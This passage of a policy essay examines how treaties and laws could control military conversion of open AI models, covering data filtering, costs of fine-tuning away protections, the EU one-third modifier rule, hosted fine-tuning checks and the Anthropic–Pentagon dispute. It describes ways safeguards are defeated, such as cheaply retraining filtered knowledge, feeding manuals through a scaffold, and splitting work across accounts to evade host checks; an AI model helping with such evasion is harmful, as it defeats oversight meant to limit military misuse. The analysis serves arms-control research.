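### Military skills are harder to separate

Biology is a favorable case for filtering. Dangerous biological knowledge consists largely of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why their filter worked, while filters for toxic language have not reliably made models more resistant. Maiwald and colleagues found something similar in proteins. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the models mostly got worse on those families and not on others, and training on related families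 did not make up for the missing ones.

Military doctrine is also easy to separate, because it comes in manuals with obvious titles. But those manuals are public, and teaching them to a model is cheap. Suppose Alibaba had filtered all military text out of Qwen3-8B, and that restoring it took as much training as O'Brien's team tested, 305 million tokens. By the standard formula, the extra work is:

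6 × 8 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At the speed and price used for SALUTE, that is about ten GPU-hours, or $100. The conversion would cost $1,680 instead of $1,580, a ratio of 1.06.

Military uses of logistics, vision and programming are harder still to block, because armies and civilian customers need the same skills. This overlap is a particular problem for the self-destructing models. If training on brigade planning and training on supermarket planning would change the weights in nearly the same way, the cosine between their gradients is close to 1. A developer could hardly force it to −1 without also breaking the model for supermarket planning.

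O'Brien's hope that data will be the bottleneck is also less realistic for armies. A small group planning a biological attack may struggle to assemble good training material, but an army already owns radar images, exercise records and after-action reports that were never in the base model's public training data.

Scher and Thiergart think an agreement to leave dangerous knowledge out of training data would be moderately easy to carry out but harder to verify, because inspectors might have to repeat parts of the training. The parties would also have to define the dangerous knowledge in advance, which could spread some of it. An advanced model might also work out what its developer had removed.

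### Attackers with a state's budget

Scher and Thiergart observe that researchers trying to prevent harmful fine-tuning mostly assume an attacker with less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. Treaty drafters have to consider states that might use more than 100 percent if they could do so secretly. No known protection would stop such a state, and by the definition above none could, since the state could train its own model with that much computation. It might still prefer to break the protections on an existing one if it had plenty of chips but lacked the engineers or data to train a good model.

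They reply that the need for secrecy limits how much compute a government can use. Even a government with enough chips to retrain a frontier model completely may be unable to use them all without another state noticing. Depending on how good the monitoring is, 1 percent may again be a realistic limit.

For Qwen3-8B, 1 percent of pre-training compute is about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly $120,000 at the same price. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it is about $6.8 million and 710,000 GPU-hours, which would be difficult to hide. A defense that reliably held until an attacker had used 1 percent of pre-training compute would therefore be worth having for the largest models. The measured figures are lower, at about 0.06 percent for the run that O'Brien's team tested and at most 0.4 percent for the largest protein model. They all come from models far smaller than those for which this shortfall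 would matter most.

### What higher costs would do for a treaty

Better protection would help inspectors by making conversions larger and slower. The table shows how a run like SALUTE's would change if protection multiplied the computation it needed. The time assumes 16 H100s, the most an owner could leave unregistered under the original version of MIRI's proposed agreement.

| Ratio | Chip cost | Time on 16 H100s | Limit that the run would reach |
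|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,580 | 1 day | None |
| 10 | $16,000 | 10 days | None |
| 43 | $69,000 | 6 weeks | MIRI's threshold for monitoring a training run |
| 190 | $300,000 | 6 months | The assumed 1 percent error in a month's accounts at a 10,000-chip site |
| 435 | $690,000 | 14 months | MIRI's ban on further training of an existing model |

*These are the author's own estimates, and they assume that the work divides evenly among the chips.*

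The ratios of 7 and 13 from the biology tests would not reach any of these limits, but a defense several times stronger would start to matter. At a ratio of 43, a conversion that now takes a day would take six weeks, long enough for an informant to report it and inspectors to arrive. A state could shorten this time by running several hidden groups of chips at once, though each additional site makes discovery more likely.

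Like export controls, this kind of protection would restrict other countries more than the developer's own. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights, which the developer can remove before release. One training run then produces a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. An army on good terms with the developer would get the complete model.

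None of these methods would prevent a conversion that doesn't change the weights. O'Brien's filtered models did well on biology questions when the relevant text came with the question. A second defense blocked this, but no combination the team tried withstood every attack. A brigade's staff could likewise use a scaffold to give a filtered model the brigade's manuals, map and fuel database. Training the model to ignore such material would also make it ignore the wholesaler's delivery schedules.

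Older models limit the benefit further, because the cost of the cheapest substitute caps the ratio. Even if Alibaba protected its next small model perfectly, a team like SALUTE's could keep using Qwen3-8B at the same cost.

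## Controls on modification and use

Downstream controls apply to whoever alters a model, hosts it or uses the result, so they could still cover an army that needs only a small model such as Qwen3-8B. The case for them is that a general-purpose model does no military harm until somebody puts it to military use. A rule that takes effect at that point does not restrict civilian users such as hospitals and wholesalers. It can also cover small models. For example, a rule on how drones may select targets would apply to a drone's vision software however little it cost to train.

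The European Commission (2025) argues in its guidelines on general-purpose AI that a developer cannot reasonably predict how a large modification by an outside party will change a model's risks, so that party should assess them.

The drawback of a rule on modification is that inspectors have to establish what the model was like before, what changed, and what the change was for, whereas under a limit on training they only have to check whether a run was larger than allowed. A hash can show that the weights have changed but not why, so someone has to read the training data or test the model.

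How a control on modification or use can be enforced depends on whether it comes from domestic law or a treaty. A government enforcing its own law can demand a company's records and fine the company for withholding them. Under a treaty, the government's own compliance is in question, and it controls the records, the buildings and the police. Most existing controls on modification and use are domestic.

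### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union has made the most precise attempt to define when a company that modifies an AI model becomes responsible for it. The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers", which are mainly the developers that put general-purpose models on the European market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model also becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

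For Qwen3-8B, the base model for the SALUTE doctrine assistant, a third is:

1.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP

SALUTE's training took 166 GPU-hours, or about 2.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The team could have trained for about 2,500 times as long, or some 410,000 GPU-hours, before it counted as a provider. A lower limit applies when the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute. For a model of this class, that limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, and SALUTE's run would still have used less than 1 percent of it.

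Other conversions give similar results. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and that gpt-oss-20b, the model EdgeRunner started from, took almost ten times fewer, so a third of its training compute is at least 70,000 H100-hours. EdgeRunner has not published its training time, but FitzGerald and colleagues trained on their 1.6 million records ten times. Even if the records averaged 1,000 tokens, a high estimate for a question and answer, that would take roughly 600 H100-hours at SALUTE's efficiency.

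Thomson Reuters' specialist model needed far more training, about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. It would exceed the threshold only if Alibaba had trained the large base model with less than 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is unlikely, because Alibaba used more than that to train the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

The limit also rises with the size of the base model. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike, since teaching the same material to a larger model takes more computation. This is fair to civilian developers, but it also allows militaries to do the most further training on the strongest base models. An army could spend about $230 million on further training of a 10²⁶ FLOP model before reaching a third of the computation used to train the original.

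The test is deliberately narrow, to spare ordinary companies paperwork. The Commission expects few modifications to meet it at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and adds that the guidelines are not legally binding. A modifier above the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the base model was already classed as having systemic risk under the Act, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks itself.

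The European Union's Joint Research Centre has considered measuring how a model's behavior has changed instead. It found thresholds hard to set for this too, and SALUTE shows why. The tuning clearly raised the model's military scores but hardly changed its general ability, so a regulator could classify the result as a new model or as the old one with some added military knowledge. Behavior also reveals little about purpose, since the untuned GPT-5 scored even higher on doctrine.

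The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether or not anyone has modified them. The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries. A company that also sells the same system to civilian customers must still follow the Act for those sales.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act within its civilian scope by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It had previously relied mostly on technical discussions with companies, which it expects to intensify (CADE, *European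 Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). An arms inspector would want much the same powers, but European governments granted them over companies and exempted their own armies.

### Fine-tuning on a company's servers

A company can clearly see how its model is being modified when the customer pays it to run the training. OpenAI and Amazon both offer this service. The company receives the training file, knows who is paying, keeps the finished weights and can test them before the customer does. A simple text classifier would have detected the military examples in SALUTE's data.

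The company might also have a legal duty to look. The Commission considers who controls the weights when deciding who has modified a model, and gives fine-tuning through a hosted service as an example. If the company keeps control of the weights, it could be responsible for the change its customer ordered.

A company that found military doctrine in a fine-tuning file would not necessarily reject it, because military fine-tuning is legal and OpenAI, Google and Amazon all sell to the armed forces. Their checks can enforce company policy and the law of the country where they are based, which would stop a foreign military institute that signed up under its own name. But the institute could use a contractor, disguise the data or split the work among accounts, as the Yemen missile cell split its coding among sessions. It could also avoid the service by downloading an open-weight model, which allows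 deeper changes.

A treaty could require hosts to report military fine-tuning to an international body. The rule would work only if hosts were willing to report on their own governments. A Chinese cloud company could hardly refuse the People's Liberation Army and then inform foreign inspectors, and an American company handling classified work would be in a similar position.

### Export rules that depend on the customer

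Some export controls depend on who will use a product and for what. American regulations require a license for many ordinary goods if the exporter knows they are going to a military user in a country such as China or Russia. European law has a comparable rule for military use in countries under an arms embargo. Unlike controls on model weights, these rules can cover a harmless-looking computer or camera.

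Evidence of export-control violations comes mostly from orders, payments, shipping papers and the buyer's address. These records are enough to prosecute a careless exporter, but there is little evidence of what happens after delivery. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a Chinese buyer's premises. Investigators can trace the parts in a wrecked drone, but only after it has been used.

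End-use rules restrain exporters and delay importers, but they do not limit what the exporting state does with the same goods. They also cannot control model weights that anyone can download.

### Anthropic's two prohibitions

In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI companies had a responsibility to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models. He was thinking mainly of cyberattacks and Anthropic's Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). By then his department had been removing Anthropic's products for three months because the company had insisted on restricting two military uses itself.

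Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, gives the fullest account of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts |
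| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and sets a deadline of 27 February to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
| 3 June | Hegseth refuses to reconsider |
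| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside a separate designation made under a narrower law |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the California judge had found that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The Washington judges applied a broader law on procurement security. They agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

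Much of the case concerned what Anthropic might do to the model. Michael had written that the company could alter the model's safeguards and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and concluded that the company might disable its software. Press reports in the court record connect this episode to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

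The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". Good motives were no defense, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same treatment.

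Anthropic has petitioned the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

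The dispute matters for arms control because it tests whether a company's use policy can bind its own government. So far the policy has delayed and embarrassed the government, but the Pentagon moved the same work to other models within months. Compliance with the policy was also hard to monitor. The one suspected use in the record came up because an executive asked a question, and nothing in the court's account suggests that Anthropic had a log of the operation.

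In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion (2026), a law professor in Amsterdam, argued that contracts would probably fail to prevent mass surveillance and that only restrictions built into the model would be reliable. The ruling makes such restrictions a commercial risk, because the Pentagon objected to the ability to make a model refuse. If the model is open-weight, an army can remove them through further training. FitzGerald and colleagues are already preparing tests of how often EdgeRunner's models refuse, since caution that suits ordinary consumers may be a fault in a model for soldiers.

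### What the other laboratories agreed to

OpenAI took Anthropic's place at the end of February. Irion writes that within days the company was trying to explain that its contract would include safeguards, particularly on surveillance of American citizens. She objects that this leaves foreigners unprotected, because American law has long allowed the interception of their communications abroad. A rival state would have the same objection. Foreigners have the most interest in limits on American military AI, but neither Anthropic's surveillance clause nor OpenAI's was written to protect them.

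Biddle found that in the original contracts of July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decisions. These prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks, where limits on use matter most. By September 2026 The Intercept had obtained OpenAI's contract for that classified work and was waiting for the other companies' contracts.

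Outsiders therefore cannot compare the limits that now apply to each laboratory. If the Pentagon has followed Hegseth's January order, the newer contracts allow any lawful use, so the effective limits are American law and the Pentagon's own policies. The main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09.

### Directive 3000.09 and legal reviews

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test these weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve some types before development begins and again before units receive them.

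The directive is a downstream control in the strict sense, since it applies to the weapon whatever model is inside. It also covers modification, because it requires further testing of a weapon that has passed its tests if the weapon's software changes how it operates. But it does not cover cyber weapons or unarmed aircraft, and a platform like Maven, which recommends targets to an officer who orders the strike, is not a weapon system as the directive uses the term.

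A breach of the directive would show up as missing approvals and test reports. Pentagon officials could see these gaps, and so could members of Congress if they asked, but a foreign government could not. The directive restrains program managers much more than the state, because the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time.

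International law has a similar requirement. Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but conducts reviews under its own policy. The ICRC's guidance extends the reviews to existing weapons if a modification alters their function. That should clearly include an update that lets a drone choose its own targets when its earlier software could only follow a target marked by the pilot.

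Routine retraining is harder to classify. Lawyers could not examine every version of a drone's vision model, but they could approve a range of changes, such as training on new images of known vehicle types, and require a new review for anything outside it. Again, only people inside the state would know whether the developers stayed within that range, because Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or show them to other governments.

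### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be the obvious way to make such limits international. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Midway through the convention's review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

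The final text contains much less than those states wanted. Løvold, who favors a treaty, followed the drafting through the last night. The conference began with Russia blocking the agenda. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Supporters then gradually retreated from a protocol to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained an instruction to negotiate and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

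Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible, and concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside this convention. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions that way. Those treaties changed the behavior of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China did not join either one. A ban on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably start without Russia, which appears to have used autonomous drones already.

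### When the state is the suspect

None of these instruments was designed to catch a government that converts models in secret.

| Instrument | Who could observe a breach | Likely evidence | Does it bind a state that wants to break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on modifiers | The Commission | Training records, tests of the model | No, because military systems are exempt |
| Checks by a company that hosts fine-tuning | The host | Training file, payments, finished weights | Only a foreign state that needs that host |
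| End-use export rules | Exporters and customs officers | Shipping papers, recovered parts | They delay the importer and leave the exporter's own forces free |
| Company use policies | The company, if it can see the use | Logs, staff reports | No, because the state can change supplier |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon officials, Congress | Approvals, test reports | No, because the Pentagon can waive or rewrite it |
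| Article 36 reviews | The state's own lawyers | Internal legal opinions | Legally yes, but no outsider checks |
| A possible treaty on autonomous weapons | Other states, investigators, victims | Wreckage, tests, military units | Legally yes, if the state joins and others enforce it |

The main objection to any treaty on modification is that a state can hide or delete the modified file. The weights of a model like Salute-LLM fit on a memory stick. An army that kept its training data could delete the model the day before an inspection and have it back about three days after the inspectors left. It could also store the data separately, and much of the data might be public documents, which would not be evidence of a violation.

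Supporters of downstream control can reply that an army needs more than a model file. It also needs weapons to carry the software, tests to show whether it works, and soldiers who have practiced with it. These are hard to hide and slow to rebuild. A government that kept a platform like Maven secret would have to hide it from most of its intended users, who would then go to war without having practiced on it.

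That reply is strong for a platform that connects a whole theater of war, but it does not work for a doctrine assistant, which needs no weapon and hardly any training, though a rival has the least to fear from such an assistant.

Attack drones are the difficult case in between. Other states can often see the factories and the flights, but soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less, so there is little training to observe. A state could build and test its drones openly with software that follows targets marked by a pilot, while holding back an update that lets the drones choose their own targets. Inspectors would find the drones compliant until someone installed the update.

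Negotiators could narrow this gap by regulating hardware. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antennas, so no operator could have called them off. A treaty could require every attack drone to have a working radio or fiber-optic link to its operator. Inspectors could check for the link in warehouses, and investigators could examine wreckage for it without decrypting any software. A drone with a link could still choose its own target, so the rule would not guarantee that a person makes the decision. It would, however, ban drones that nobody can stop after launch. To break the rule, a state would have to omit or disable a part on thousands of aircraft.

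Under such a rule, a drone would have to turn back whenever it lost contact with its pilot, so jamming could easily defeat it. The rule would therefore have to allow a drone to finish an attack on a target that its pilot had already marked, as Ukraine's guided drones do. Inspectors would then again have to read the software to learn whether a pilot had marked a target.
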